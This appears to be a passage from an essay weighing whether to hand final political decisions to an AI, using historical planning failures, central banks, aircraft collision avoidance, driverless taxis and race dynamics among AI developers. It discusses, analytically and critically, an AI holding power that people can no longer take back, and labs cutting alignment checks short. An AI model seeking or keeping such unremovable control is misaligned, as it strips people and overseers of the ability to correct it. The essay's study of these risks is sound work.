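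Undoing the policy took so long partly because the policy itself gave experts reason to distrust the evidence against it. Surveys in 1991 and 1992 put fertility at 1.65 and 1.52 births per woman, low enough for the government to relax the policy. But parents had good reason to hide unauthorised births, so experts assumed the surveys had missed many children, and the official estimate stayed at about 1.8. The demographer Guo Zhigang argued in 2004 that fertility had fallen below 1.5, and most of his colleagues disagreed. Later census data showed he was right. Guo and colleagues conclude that the error delayed reform by more than ten years.

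Another research team then forecast that births would surge to almost 50 million a year if the government let all couples have two children in 2012. The government relaxed the one-child rule only partly in 2013 and ended it in 2015. Births in China rose briefly to about 18 million a year, then fell to 7.9 million in 2025, and the government now pays people to have children. Fortune's *China birth rate hits lowest since 1949 in blow to baby drive* (2026) attributes part of the decline to the one-child rule, which had reduced the number of potential mothers.

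### England's calculated grades

English pupils usually take A level exams at 18, and universities use the results to decide whom to admit. When the government cancelled the exams in March 2020 because of the pandemic, the regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to estimate the grade each pupil would have got and to rank the pupils in each subject.

Ofqual had reason to distrust teachers' grades. Accepting them would have raised the share of A*s, the highest grade, from 7.7% to 13.9% in a single year, according to its report *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). Almost all the teachers it interviewed had predicted how each pupil would do on a good day. Some schools were also more optimistic than others, so a pupil with a strict teacher could have lost a university place to a weaker pupil with a generous one. Ofqual had nothing obvious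 to gain from lowering anyone's grade, and it wanted grades to mean the same across schools and from one year to the next. It tested several models, checked them for bias against protected groups, and made some choices in the pupils' favour.

The chosen model first predicted how many pupils at each school would get each grade, using the school's past results in the subject and adjusting for how well this year's pupils had done in earlier exams. The exam boards then gave out those grades in the order the teachers had ranked the pupils. Suppose a school enters 20 pupils for chemistry, and the model predicts two A*s, four As, six Bs, five Cs and three Ds. The top two pupils get A*s, the next four get As, and so on. If the teachers had proposed three A*s, five As, six Bs, four Cs and two Ds, six pupils would go down a grade without anyone having looked at their work.

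Ofqual used local knowledge, but mostly the part that fitted into a ranking. A teacher could report that Amira was better at chemistry than Ben, but not that both were much better than anyone the school had taught before. Where a school had fewer than about 15 pupils in a subject, the model gave more weight to the teachers' grades, since statistics are unreliable for small groups. This was a sensible adjustment, but it created a new inequality, because pupils in small classes benefited more from their teachers' optimism than pupils in large ones.

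People had warned Ofqual and the government about the main flaw before results day. In one of the released emails published by Schools Week (2021), the sender warned that the method would judge pupils on their schools' past results and penalise improving schools. Ofqual published a film and a factsheet about the model but held back the precise details until results day, according to a letter to heads of schools and colleges (2020). Outsiders therefore couldn't check the final version against real pupils before it affected them.

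On 13 August, pupils learned that the boards had lowered 39.1% of teachers' grades, or about 280,000 entries. Schools Week's *A level results 2020* (2020) reported that most of these went down by one grade and 3.3% by two, and that more than a third of sixth-form college principals saw little or no resemblance between the calculated grades and their colleges' past results. Tes' *A levels 2020* (2020) reported that 2.26% of grades went up. Overall, results were still slightly better than in 2019. A minister looking at national averages would have seen a success even if a pupil had missed a place in medicine by one grade because of a stranger's guess about her school.

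In Ofqual's own accuracy tests on 2019 data, the model predicted at least nine in ten pupils' grades to within one grade in 51 of the 55 A-level subjects tested. Ofqual reasonably compared this with the usual consistency of exam marking. But an error of one grade can decide which university a pupil attends, and in an ordinary year the pupil would at least have sat the exam.

On 17 August, after days of protest, the government and Ofqual abandoned the calculated grades. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, still called the model the "fairest possible", but said it had produced too many inconsistencies for appeals to resolve, according to Research Professional News' *U-turn over exams fiasco sees A level students get teacher-assessed grades*. Pupils received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. The reversal was quick partly because the teachers' grades were still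 on file. It also brought back the problem the model was meant to solve, since pupils with cautious teachers now competed against pupils with optimistic ones.

### Scott's four conditions

Why did the English mistake last four days and the Chinese one 35 years? Scott argues that the worst disasters of state planning require four things together:

1. The state arranges people and land so that officials can count and manage them. He calls this making a society "legible", and it includes ordinary things such as surnames, maps and censuses.
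2. The planners hold a "high-modernist" faith that science can redesign society from top to bottom.
3. An authoritarian state is willing and able to impose the design by force.
4. Society is too weak to resist, often after war, revolution or economic collapse.

The first two conditions can be harmless, and every welfare state needs the first. Scott writes that when planners have to negotiate with organised citizens, their ambitions can lead to useful reforms. Tanzania and China broadly met all four conditions. England met the first and, if trust in a statistical model counts, part of the second, but pupils could protest and ministers had to face voters.

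| Case | Scale | Who could stop it | Time until reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanzania | At least 5 million people forced to move | Party leaders; critics risked arrest | About a decade |
| China | One-child limit for most couples | Party leaders; lenient officials lost promotion | 35 years |
| England | About 280,000 grades lowered | Ministers, under pressure from pupils, parents and the press | 4 days |

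Three cases can illustrate Scott's theory but can't confirm it, and they differed in other ways. A grade, for example, is much easier to restore than a village or a generation of children. Still, the English planners were no wiser about their model's main flaw than the others were about theirs. They had been warned and went ahead anyway. The outcome in England was different because the people harmed could make the planners stop.

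Scott also explains why the plans go wrong. Any working arrangement depends on habits and improvisations that nobody has written down, so workers can bring a factory almost to a halt just by following every rule exactly. A planner who replaces a village's arrangements with written rules is, in effect, forcing the villagers to work that way.

An AI with the final say could meet the third condition without being cruel, because the condition requires only the power to enforce decisions. The handover itself would meet the fourth once people had given up the means of taking back control. The AI might not share the planners' overconfidence, since a well-designed system could judge its own uncertainty much better than Song or Nyerere judged theirs. But that would leave only one of Scott's conditions unmet, and people would be relying on the AI to keep it unmet.

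### What the critics of Scott get right

Scott chose to write about failures, and we can't judge from ten disasters how risky central planning is unless we know whether there were twelve such plans or a thousand. He had written a chapter on the Tennessee Valley Authority, the American programme of dams and rural development, but cut it to shorten the book. Some top-down programmes have clearly worked. In China, under-five deaths fell from 206 to 111 per 1,000 births over roughly the two decades before 1970, and Guo and colleagues credit state campaigns of vaccination, hygiene and basic medicine. The same party, equally confident in its right to direct people's lives, saved a very large number of children. Vaccination may have suited central direction better than the siting of houses did, because a vaccine works much the same way in every village, while the best place for a house varies.

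Local judgement can also be cruel. White officials in the American South defended segregated schools as a local matter until courts and federal troops overruled them. In China, the preference for sons was a local value, and the birth quota made its effects worse. Scott admits that practical knowledge is often tied to domination and exclusion. Local people can also make honest mistakes. Teachers in England knew their pupils better than Ofqual did, but they overestimated many of their grades.

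Others think Scott blames planning for harm caused by force. *A review of Seeing Like a State in six tweets* compares his four conditions to the causes of a wildfire: dry brush, a long drought, a strong wind and an arsonist. Authoritarianism corresponds to the arsonist, so on this view it should have been Scott's main subject. Tanzania's history provides some support. Nyerere had argued that force would fail because it alienates people, and the worst harm came after he used it anyway.

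But the voluntary schemes of the 1960s did badly too. According to Scott, most people who assessed them considered them failures, and officials closed them or let them decline. The planners' ignorance was enough to make a scheme fail, but it took force to make millions of people suffer, because families who could refuse didn't move to a village without water. Nyerere's good intentions gave him a reason to use force. He believed that the villages were good for people, so he took their refusal to move as evidence that they needed more pressure rather than as evidence that something was wrong with the villages.

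These cases support the modest part of the benevolent-motives thesis, that sincere people can take control away from those they mean to help. But they are poor evidence that benevolence was the main cause, because Tanzanian officials protected their own power and Deng wanted legitimacy. Only Ofqual seems to have had little to gain, and its mistake did the least damage.

### Would an AI know enough?

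Many of the planners' mistakes were about plain facts that a well-equipped AI could find out. Just after the Second World War, for example, Britain's colonial government and a subsidiary of Unilever planned to grow peanuts on 3 million acres in what is now Tanzania. They surveyed the land for nine weeks, much of it from the air, and missed the clay that set hard in the dry season. When they gave up in 1950, they had harvested fewer peanuts than they had sown. An AI that had satellite images and soil sensors, and could talk to all the farmers in their own languages, would probably have warned them in time.

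*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI weakens Hayek's case in two ways. It can record practical knowledge that people used to keep in their heads, and it can process far more information than a head office could. Both make it more efficient to move decisions to the centre. The paper predicts larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and finds early evidence largely consistent with this. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also warn that people may then have less reason to acquire skills, and that economic power at the centre can become political power. If they are right, AI could reduce local knowledge as well as collect it, because few people will spend years getting to know a river or a classroom if nobody needs them to make decisions about it.

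The economist Daron Acemoglu doubts that any language model could handle the kind of knowledge Hayek meant. Hayek was concerned with how people create information as they adapt to change, as well as how they use it, and he wrote that such knowledge "cannot enter into statistics". Acemoglu's doubt seems too pessimistic about knowledge people already have, because a language model can use a recording of a farmer explaining her field, even though the recording isn't a statistic. His doubt is more convincing about knowledge that people haven't created yet.

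Collecting facts is also harder when people know what the collector will do with them. Chinese parents hid children from surveys because the answers could lead to a fine. Tanzanian officials inflated their counts because the totals affected their careers. A governing AI might catch most of these lies by checking sources against each other. But people would have a reason to mislead it as long as it made decisions they disliked, and they would have more reasons as it took on more decisions.

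Some facts never come into existence, such as the grade a pupil would have got in an exam she didn't sit. Ofqual acknowledged this when it wrote, "We will never know." A better model would have made smaller errors on average, but it could not have shown how she would have done on the day, or how much more she would have revised in May if the exam had gone ahead.

Preferences divide in a similar way. Some exist before anyone asks about them. A resident who takes the 7:40 bus every day wants that bus to run, and an AI can learn this from ticket records. Others form only when people face a choice. If a city has to choose between two libraries and a clinic, many residents will start with no view. They form one by visiting a library, hearing from a nurse, arguing with a neighbour and realising that the decision is theirs. An AI might predict where the argument would end, but the outcome could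 depend on who spoke first or which example people happened to remember. In that case, there would be no single answer to discover in advance, however much data the AI had. Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI act on what people would want if they had thought further has the same problem whenever further thought could lead them to more than one conclusion.

The AI could deal with part of this problem by letting farmers decide where to live and parents decide how many children to have, and then responding to their decisions. Hayek's argument supports this restraint, but it does not show that voters must keep the final say, because a ruler who understood Hayek could leave most decisions to individuals and still be impossible to remove. Some choices, such as the one between the libraries and the clinic, are also collective. If the residents only advise and the AI decides, they have less reason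 to think the question through, so the AI would be consulting poorly formed opinions.

Even a patient and observant ruler would find it hard to separate what people want from what they have come to want under its rule. Young Chinese adults now say they want small families, and Guo and colleagues find that this is partly because they grew up without siblings under the one-child policy. An AI that surveyed them today would correctly report that few want three children. If it had been in charge since 1980, it could mistake this effect of its own policy for proof that it had always understood what people wanted.

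## When has giving up decisions worked well?

Giving up decisions has sometimes worked better than it did with Tanzania's villages, China's one-child policy and England's calculated grades. Most rich countries leave interest rates to unelected officials, airline pilots follow a computer's instructions to climb or descend, and people in several American cities ride in driverless taxis. These arrangements have mostly worked, or are at least defensible. They are no more representative than James C. Scott's failures, so they can't be used to estimate how often giving up a decision turns out well. They are more useful for seeing which powers people kept.

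### Interest rates

A central bank can slow inflation by raising interest rates, which makes borrowing more expensive and usually puts some people out of work. Politicians who control the rate have a reason to cut it before an election, because a cut raises spending quickly and prices only later. Workers and firms know this, so even when a finance minister sincerely promises to prevent inflation, they may expect it and raise wages and prices. The promise is easier to believe if someone who doesn't face re-election sets the rate.

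Prices in New Zealand rose by more than 10% a year for much of the 1970s and 1980s. Under a 1989 law, the finance minister and the governor of the Reserve Bank agreed on a public inflation target, at first 0 to 2%, and the governor decided how to meet it. The government could dismiss a governor who performed badly. It could also override the target for up to a year, but only by a published order.

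Britain followed on 6 May 1997, when the chancellor, Gordon Brown, announced that the Bank of England would set interest rates. Labour had won a general election five days earlier. A nine-member committee votes on the rate. The government chooses the inflation target, originally 2.5%, and the governor must write the chancellor an open letter if inflation misses it by more than one percentage point. In extreme economic circumstances, the Treasury can take the decision back for up to three months with Parliament's approval.

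Elected politicians in both countries therefore kept the power to set the goal and delegated the choice of how to meet it. New Zealand's politicians used that power to widen the target in 1996, to give the bank a second goal of high employment in 2018, and to remove that second goal in 2023.

Inflation in New Zealand was within the target range by the end of 1991, and no governor of the Bank of England had to write a letter explaining a missed inflation target until 2007. In 1993 the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries and found that inflation since the 1950s had been lower in those with more independent central banks, without visibly lower growth or higher unemployment.

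It is harder to show that independence caused low inflation. New Zealand's inflation had peaked at almost 19% in 1987, partly because of a new sales tax, and was already below 10% when the law took effect. Britain adopted an inflation target in 1992, while the chancellor still set interest rates, and inflation was close to 2.5% before Brown's announcement. Inflation also fell in most other rich countries in the 1990s. The economist Adam Posen argued that low inflation and independent central banks occur together across countries because a financial industry strong enough to demand one tends to get the other as well.

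The bond market provides perhaps the best evidence of a real effect. Soon after Brown's announcement, the long-term inflation rate implied by the prices of British government bonds fell by roughly half a percentage point. The economy could not have changed that quickly, so investors probably trusted the Bank more than they had trusted chancellors.

Independence had drawbacks and limits too. New Zealand's unemployment reached about 11% in the early 1990s, though other reforms contributed to that, and British inflation hit 11.1% in October 2022, when the Bank had full control of interest rates. The motives weren't purely public-spirited either. Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, suggests in the Mercatus Center's *Paul Tucker on Central Bank Independence and Unelected Power* that Labour gave up the decision partly to protect itself. He says right-wing parties expect the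 left to mismanage interest rates and lose office over it.

### Tucker's tests

Tucker helped to run an independent central bank, but he thinks democracies have given unelected officials too much power. People put up with bad policies partly because they can vote out the government responsible, and they can't do that to a central banker. Tucker (2018), in *Unelected Power*, proposes three conditions that a decision should meet before a legislature gives it to an independent agency:

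1. The public broadly agrees on what the agency should achieve.
2. Politicians would struggle to make a believable commitment to that goal if they kept the decision.
3. The agency won't have to make big choices about who gains and who loses, or about society's basic values.

Keeping inflation low arguably meets all three. Taxes and social security fail the third, so Tucker would leave them to elected politicians.

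Tucker also sets out rules for how to delegate. The legislature should debate the goal in public and make it specific enough to monitor. Inside the agency, a committee should make decisions, with one vote per member, which spreads power and lets outsiders see disagreements. The agency should publish the principles it will follow, and politicians should settle in advance what happens when an emergency pushes the agency to the limits of its powers. The legislature must also keep the power to change or abolish the arrangement. *Central Banking and the Rule of Law* (Tucker, 2020) describes an independent central bank as existing "at the assembly's pleasure".

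Tucker considers expertise a necessary but not sufficient reason to give up a decision, because a government can benefit from experts' knowledge by having them advise it in public while an elected politician decides. This is a serious problem for the usual argument for a handover, which starts from the AI's superior judgement. If an AI forecasts pension costs better than anyone in the city, for example, the council can use it as an adviser, publishing its forecasts and still holding the vote.

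A better argument for handover is that it could make long-term promises more credible. A council that promises to fund pensions for forty years will face ten elections in that time, while an AI that doesn't have to win elections might keep the promise. This is a fair argument for delegating the pension fund. But Tucker observes that most of government has trouble making believable promises, so this argument alone would justify delegating nearly everything, which his other two conditions are meant to prevent.

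Legislators also need to understand what they have given away, or they can't question the agency or explain its job to voters. Tucker doubts that many of them could explain the "equilibrium real interest rate", which most formulas for setting interest rates depend on, but he thinks they could explain why low and stable inflation is good. He would therefore rather give a central bank a target than write a formula into law. A legislature could probably also explain an AI's target for hospital waiting times, but an instruction to govern well is too vague for anyone to monitor.

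Even in a well-designed agency, officials need a reason to stick to their instructions. Tucker argues that central bankers care more about earning the respect of the public and their peers for doing the job they were given than about popularity or their next post. The same motive can't be assumed in an AI, which might not care about anyone's respect. Its makers would have to train it to be as loyal to its instructions, and somebody would have to check that they had succeeded.

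Central banks themselves no longer clearly meet the tests. A central bank that lends to other banks in a crisis needs to know which of them are sound, so it seeks a role in supervising them and then in writing their rules. After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks also bought enormous quantities of bonds, which affected who could borrow and whose assets rose in value. Supervisors say they can't publish an individual bank's condition, so legislators can't judge their work until a bank fails. Tucker calls this a "trust us" regime and thinks it is incompatible with democratic values.

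Summers, whose research had helped make the case for central bank independence, told Tucker in 2017 that independence might no longer be justifiable in its current form. His reasons were that the main problem was now too little inflation and that monetary policy had moved closer to matters that democracies normally leave to politicians. The inflation of 2022 badly weakened the first reason, but the second is still valid. It also applies to any AI that begins with a narrow job and acquires related ones because it is good at the original job.

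### Two planes over Lake Constance

Pilots have given up a much smaller decision, but more completely. Airliners carry a collision avoidance system, TCAS, that works independently of air traffic control. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an account from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, explains how it works. Each plane's computer sends radio signals to nearby aircraft and uses the replies to work out their distance, height and closing speed, and then the time until the planes are closest. Above 20,000 feet, it warns the pilots of traffic when 48 seconds remain. At 35 seconds it gives an order, and the two computers coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". Pilots should respond within five seconds. The system keeps checking, and can tell them to climb or descend faster, or reverse the order.

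On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev taking 60 passengers to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo plane were heading for the same point, 36,000 feet above the German town of Überlingen. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both, and he was also guiding a late arrival on another screen ten feet away. Maintenance had disabled his visual collision alert. It had also disabled the main telephone line, so a German controller who saw the danger called three times without getting through.

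The Zurich controller noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed. In the Tupolev, a copilot pointed out that TCAS said to climb, and the commander replied that the controller "is guiding us down". The controller, who had no display of the TCAS orders, told the Tupolev's crew to descend faster. He also told them to look for the other plane on their right, when it was coming from their left. The planes collided 36 seconds after the first TCAS order, killing all 71 people on the two planes.

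By then the Boeing had descended about 1,100 feet, partly because its crew had followed a TCAS instruction to descend faster as the Tupolev came down with it. If the Tupolev had ignored all instructions and flown level, the planes would probably have missed each other by several hundred feet. The system failed because only one crew followed it.

The Tupolev's crew had reason to obey the controller. Their flight manual put the controller's instructions first, and the manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a "backup" to air traffic control. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, had offered better advice. In a letter after the crash, ICAO (2002) cited training guidance from 1997 that pilots should follow TCAS when it conflicted with the controller. But the official German inquiry, the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004),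 found the rules as a whole incomplete and partly contradictory. There had also been a warning in January 2001, when two Japanese airliners came very close after one crew obeyed a controller and the other obeyed TCAS. A last-second dive seriously injured nine people.

In November 2003, ICAO made the priority explicit (Flight Safety Foundation, 2004). Its amended procedures require pilots to follow a TCAS order at once, even against a controller's instruction, and forbid them to manoeuvre in the opposite direction (ICAO, 2003). Pilots may refuse if obeying would endanger the aircraft, and warnings of a stall, wind shear or approaching ground take precedence. Engineers later revised the TCAS software so that it reverses its orders more readily when one crew goes the wrong way.

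This case counts against the common belief that, for safety, a person should always be able to overrule the machine. Joseph Raz's diabetic loses the benefit of her insulin pump if she overrules it whenever she disagrees. A pilot who does the same with a collision avoidance system can also kill people in another plane who obeyed theirs. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) explains that the orders given to the two planes complement each other, so a controller who doesn't know about them can direct one plane into the other.

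But pilots gave up their discretion over one choice, for less than a minute at a time. Governments kept the power to rewrite the rule, and investigators could use the flight recorders to find out what had gone wrong.

### Driverless taxis

Supporters of a handover cite self-driving cars more than any other example. According to Mills, they argue that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, it is logical for people to drive far less, if at all. The statistics are now good enough to test whether the cars are safer.

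The strongest independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. The main difficulty was that companies had to report even tiny scrapes, while people often fail to report crashes that injure someone. The researchers therefore read descriptions of 736 incidents involving several companies' automated cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, counting doubtful cases as reported.

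Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. It was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo did slightly worse than human drivers, though that comparison is based on two crashes.

Waymo's own figures are newer and more favourable. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than average drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death (about 3 instead of 58).

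Waymo, which has a commercial interest in the result, chose that comparison, and the choice affects how much safer its cars appear. For San Francisco, Waymo assumes that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put the figure at 1.27. Part of the difference is that Waymo gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars mostly drive, and raises the human rate to account for the roughly one-third of injury crashes that people don't report. Both adjustments are reasonable, and Waymo publishes the data so that others can check them. Its cars do better than human drivers on either figure, but the exact percentages are uncertain because they depend on which figure is used.

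The comparisons also leave out a good deal:

- They cover ordinary streets in cities with hardly any snow, and exclude freeways.
- Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car, which has nobody inside to injure.
- The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a sober and attentive person may do much better than it.
- Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for help in confusing situations, so the record belongs partly to people.

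Deaths are the hardest outcome to compare. The IIHS study found no fatal crashes involving Waymo in 50 million miles, but average human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.1 over that distance, and about a third of the time they would have none. Waymo says even its larger total mileage is too small for a reliable comparison of deaths alone.

Waymo's safety record doesn't show that other companies' self-driving cars are safe. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a car from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise dragged a woman whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Both programmes shut down. Teoh and colleagues couldn't calculate a crash rate for Cruise because it didn't publish its cars' mileage in enough detail, and no national rule required it to. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey says the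 cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

Waymo's crash rate is enough to justify letting it drive in these cities, and probably enough to make people there reconsider driving themselves. But we can't determine from a crash rate whether a city should have fewer cars altogether, or what it owes taxi drivers who lose their jobs.

### Is governing this kind of task?

The three cases have a good deal in common, and governing a society shares little of it.

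| | Interest rates | Collision avoidance | Driverless taxis | Governing a society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Set an interest rate | Tell pilots to climb or descend | Drive within a set area | Almost anything |
| Goal | A published inflation target | Keep the planes apart | Arrive without a crash | In dispute |
| Measure of success | Price index | Distance between planes | Crashes per mile | No agreed measure |
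| Time until results are known | One to two years | Seconds | Months | Years to generations |
| Who can take the power back | The legislature | Governments, through aviation rules | State and federal regulators | Nobody, after a handover |

Of the three cases, setting interest rates is the closest to ordinary government, and it has the weakest evidence that giving up decisions worked. Economists still disagree about how much central bank independence lowered inflation, and complaints about central banks are strongest where their work affects who gets what. If this pattern continues, evidence from narrow tasks will be least informative about the decisions that a handover to AI would add.

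Some parts of government do resemble these cases. A city could let an AI time its traffic lights, detect leaks in its water pipes or schedule its ambulances, and find out within months whether the results had improved. A hundred such successes would be good evidence that the AI was competent at many jobs, but they would not settle how to divide money among those jobs, just as accurate forecasts could not settle the choice between the libraries and the clinic.

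It is also hard to test an AI on rare decisions, because there are too few of them. To be 95% confident that an AI makes a disastrous mistake in fewer than one in 100 decisions of some kind, people would need to see about 300 in a row without a disaster. Waymo's cars make that many decisions in a few minutes, but a country that faced one serious threat of war a year would need three centuries. Simulations could help, but only as far as they resembled real crises, and people would need real crises to check the resemblance.

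The good results also depended partly on the power to intervene. Regulators could stop a dangerous taxi service, ICAO could change a rule that had contributed to 71 deaths, and New Zealand's politicians could revise a target they no longer liked. A record achieved under such supervision is evidence about AI and its supervisors together. A handover would remove the supervisors, and none of these cases has tested that.

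## How can good intentions produce a bad handover?

A handover could leave people worse off, or be something most of them would have refused, even if everyone involved meant well. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have studied several ways this happens, mostly without AI in mind. Some of these mechanisms affect only people who want to help others, while the rest require only confidence and would mislead a selfish person just as easily.

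### One optimist is enough

In 1859 a wealthy grazier named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia, reportedly saying that a few "could do little harm". Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

When any one of several well-meaning actors can act alone, the one who most overestimates the benefit tends to act. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse and use Austin's rabbits to illustrate it in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016).

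Suppose several AI developers could each release a superintelligence that would have the final say over the world's important decisions. Each developer wants to release it only if doing so would benefit humanity, but release would in fact do harm. Each estimates the value of release, and the estimate equals the true value plus a random error. The errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, so nobody is biased. Let the harm equal one standard deviation of these errors, roughly the size of a typical mistake.

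A developer acts if its own estimate is positive, which takes an error of more than one standard deviation in the optimistic direction. The chance of that is about 16%. The chance that *N* developers all avoid the mistake is 0.84^*N*, so the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.84^*N*. This is 58% for five developers and 82% for ten, although their average estimate is close to the truth.

Harm is measured here in standard deviations of people's estimates, so even a terrible outcome can be only one standard deviation below zero if people know very little about it. Nobody has ever handed a society to an AI, so estimates of the result probably vary enormously. If better evidence halved everyone's errors, the same harm would be two standard deviations below zero, and the chance that at least one of ten developers acted would fall from 82% to about 21%.

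The calculation also assumes that the developers make their mistakes independently. The table shows what happens if they don't, and compares letting anyone act with requiring a majority vote.

| Developers' errors | One developer | Any one of five | Any one of ten | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 16% | 58% | 82% | 3% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 16% | 41% | 54% | 11% |
| Identical | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |

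Shared errors weaken the curse, because ten developers who read the same essays and hire from the same universities have fewer separate chances to go wrong. But they also make voting, the obvious remedy, less effective. A vote among five independent developers cuts the risk from 58% to 3%, but a vote among five who think identically doesn't reduce it. Similar AI models tend to make the same mistakes, so developers who asked them for advice would move towards the bottom row.

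The same arithmetic applies when one actor can block something good. If a global pause in AI development would help the world by one standard deviation but required all ten developers to join, there would be an 82% chance that at least one wrongly refused.

Real people only partly fit the model. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen et al., 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 people, including elected policymakers, doctors, judges and AI researchers. Participants often went ahead when an act looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which held some of them back. The tendency to go ahead was usually stronger, but the dislike of sole responsibility reduced the problem when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

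A decision by a handful of AI companies would fit that description, so 58% is probably too high for them. But a company won't feel solely responsible if it thinks a rival would do the same next month.

An actor can also correct for the curse on her own. Someone who would act when nine others had declined should suspect that she is the most mistaken of the ten. In one version of the model, an initiative is as likely to be good as bad, and errors in estimating its value are as large as the spread of true values. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of four actors should then act only if her estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that the curse does not afflict everyone in this position.

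The strongest evidence against worrying about the curse is that many advances came from mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that the people who first described the curse concede this. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most officials with his access would presumably have voted against the leak. But Ellsberg gave the public information it could use to judge its government, whereas a developer who imposed a handover would be taking decisions away from the public. People may also remember successful mavericks better than failed ones.

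The model assumes benevolent actors, but its result doesn't depend on their benevolence. Self-interested bidders at an auction make the same mistake, and the winner tends to pay too much. The curse requires several people who can each act alone and who trust their own estimates.

### The lesser-evil race

In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off an explosive chain reaction, and he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out he changed his mind, because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. He confided in colleagues, and this set off Britain's bomb project. He later joined the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, but left after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat, and the project continued without him.

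*AI 2040* suspects that the head of each AI company thinks himself a lesser evil than China's leader, Xi Jinping, or a rival chief executive. If so, they may be reasoning as Rotblat did in 1939, which would explain why people who fear superintelligence hurry to build it.

A small example shows how this reasoning can go wrong even if nobody is lying. Two equally careful companies would each run a 10% risk of disaster without hurrying, but each believes the other's risk is 30%. When they are equally likely to finish first, each puts the overall risk at 20%. Hurrying would raise a company's own risk to 15% but give it a 90% chance of finishing first. Each company therefore calculates that hurrying would lower the overall risk to 16.5% (0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 30%) and concludes that it is the responsible choice. Both hurry, neither gains a lead, and the true risk rises from 10% to 15%.

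This happened because the companies had a low opinion of each other. If each had estimated the other's risk at 10%, it would have calculated that hurrying raised the risk to 14.5%, and both would have kept to the slower pace.

Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic employee who led its research infrastructure team, argued in an open letter of December 2026 that the company's belief in its own care creates "a strong altruistic case" for staying ahead, which then makes it easier to compromise on safety (Faisal, 2026, *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*). The more charitably Anthropic viewed its competitors, he wrote, "the harder it becomes to justify its own acceleration on safety grounds".

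Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, denies that Anthropic's strategy is to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. He wants a "Race to the Top", in which responsible companies attract better staff and rivals copy them to keep up. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says then become much more interested in that practice. But he admits to "a real tension", because a company's lead gives it more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field.

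A race could lead to a bad handover by leaving less time to check that the AI is aligned. The case for a handover depends on that check, but a company a few weeks ahead of a rival it distrusts would have a reason to cut it short. The company might also let AI make decisions that people would make too slowly.

A developer who wanted only money would race too, but the lesser-evil argument depends on some benevolence and a lot of self-confidence, because it appeals to people who would otherwise refuse to take part. Rotblat, for example, refused until he feared for other people.

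### Should careful companies stop alone?

Scott Alexander and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, disagree about whether well-meaning developers should race at all. Alexander coined the name SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", for a position he opposes. As he describes it, SURA makes three demands of those who take the dangers of AI seriously:

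- A company should stop work, whether or not it expects its rivals to stop.
- Its employees should resign, including those who work on alignment.
- A country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if other countries race on.

Alexander would still prefer a global pause, but he complains that SURA has no plan for what happens if the race continues anyway. The careful companies would then have given up their place to careless ones. Researchers would also lose the chance to study alignment using AI just short of superintelligence, which may be the most useful kind for that work. Under his Plan C, which is meant for this situation, the careful companies would eventually pause together and use their lead to work on safety.

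Mowshowitz (2026) criticizes this argument in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, but he accepts part of it. He agrees that a global pause probably won't happen, and that in many of the futures where humanity does well, it does so through something like Plan C. But he thinks people who help to build something that might kill everyone should still stop, and that reasonable forms of SURA would probably help Plan C too.

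*Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026), an essay sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, adds an economic argument for Alexander's side. Extra monitoring and delays cost money, and a company can afford them only if it has a lead and some market power. But Decker also argues that nobody will ever know for certain that alignment is solved. He means this as an objection to pausing until alignment is solved, but it is at least as strong an objection to an irreversible handover, which would rely on that knowledge.

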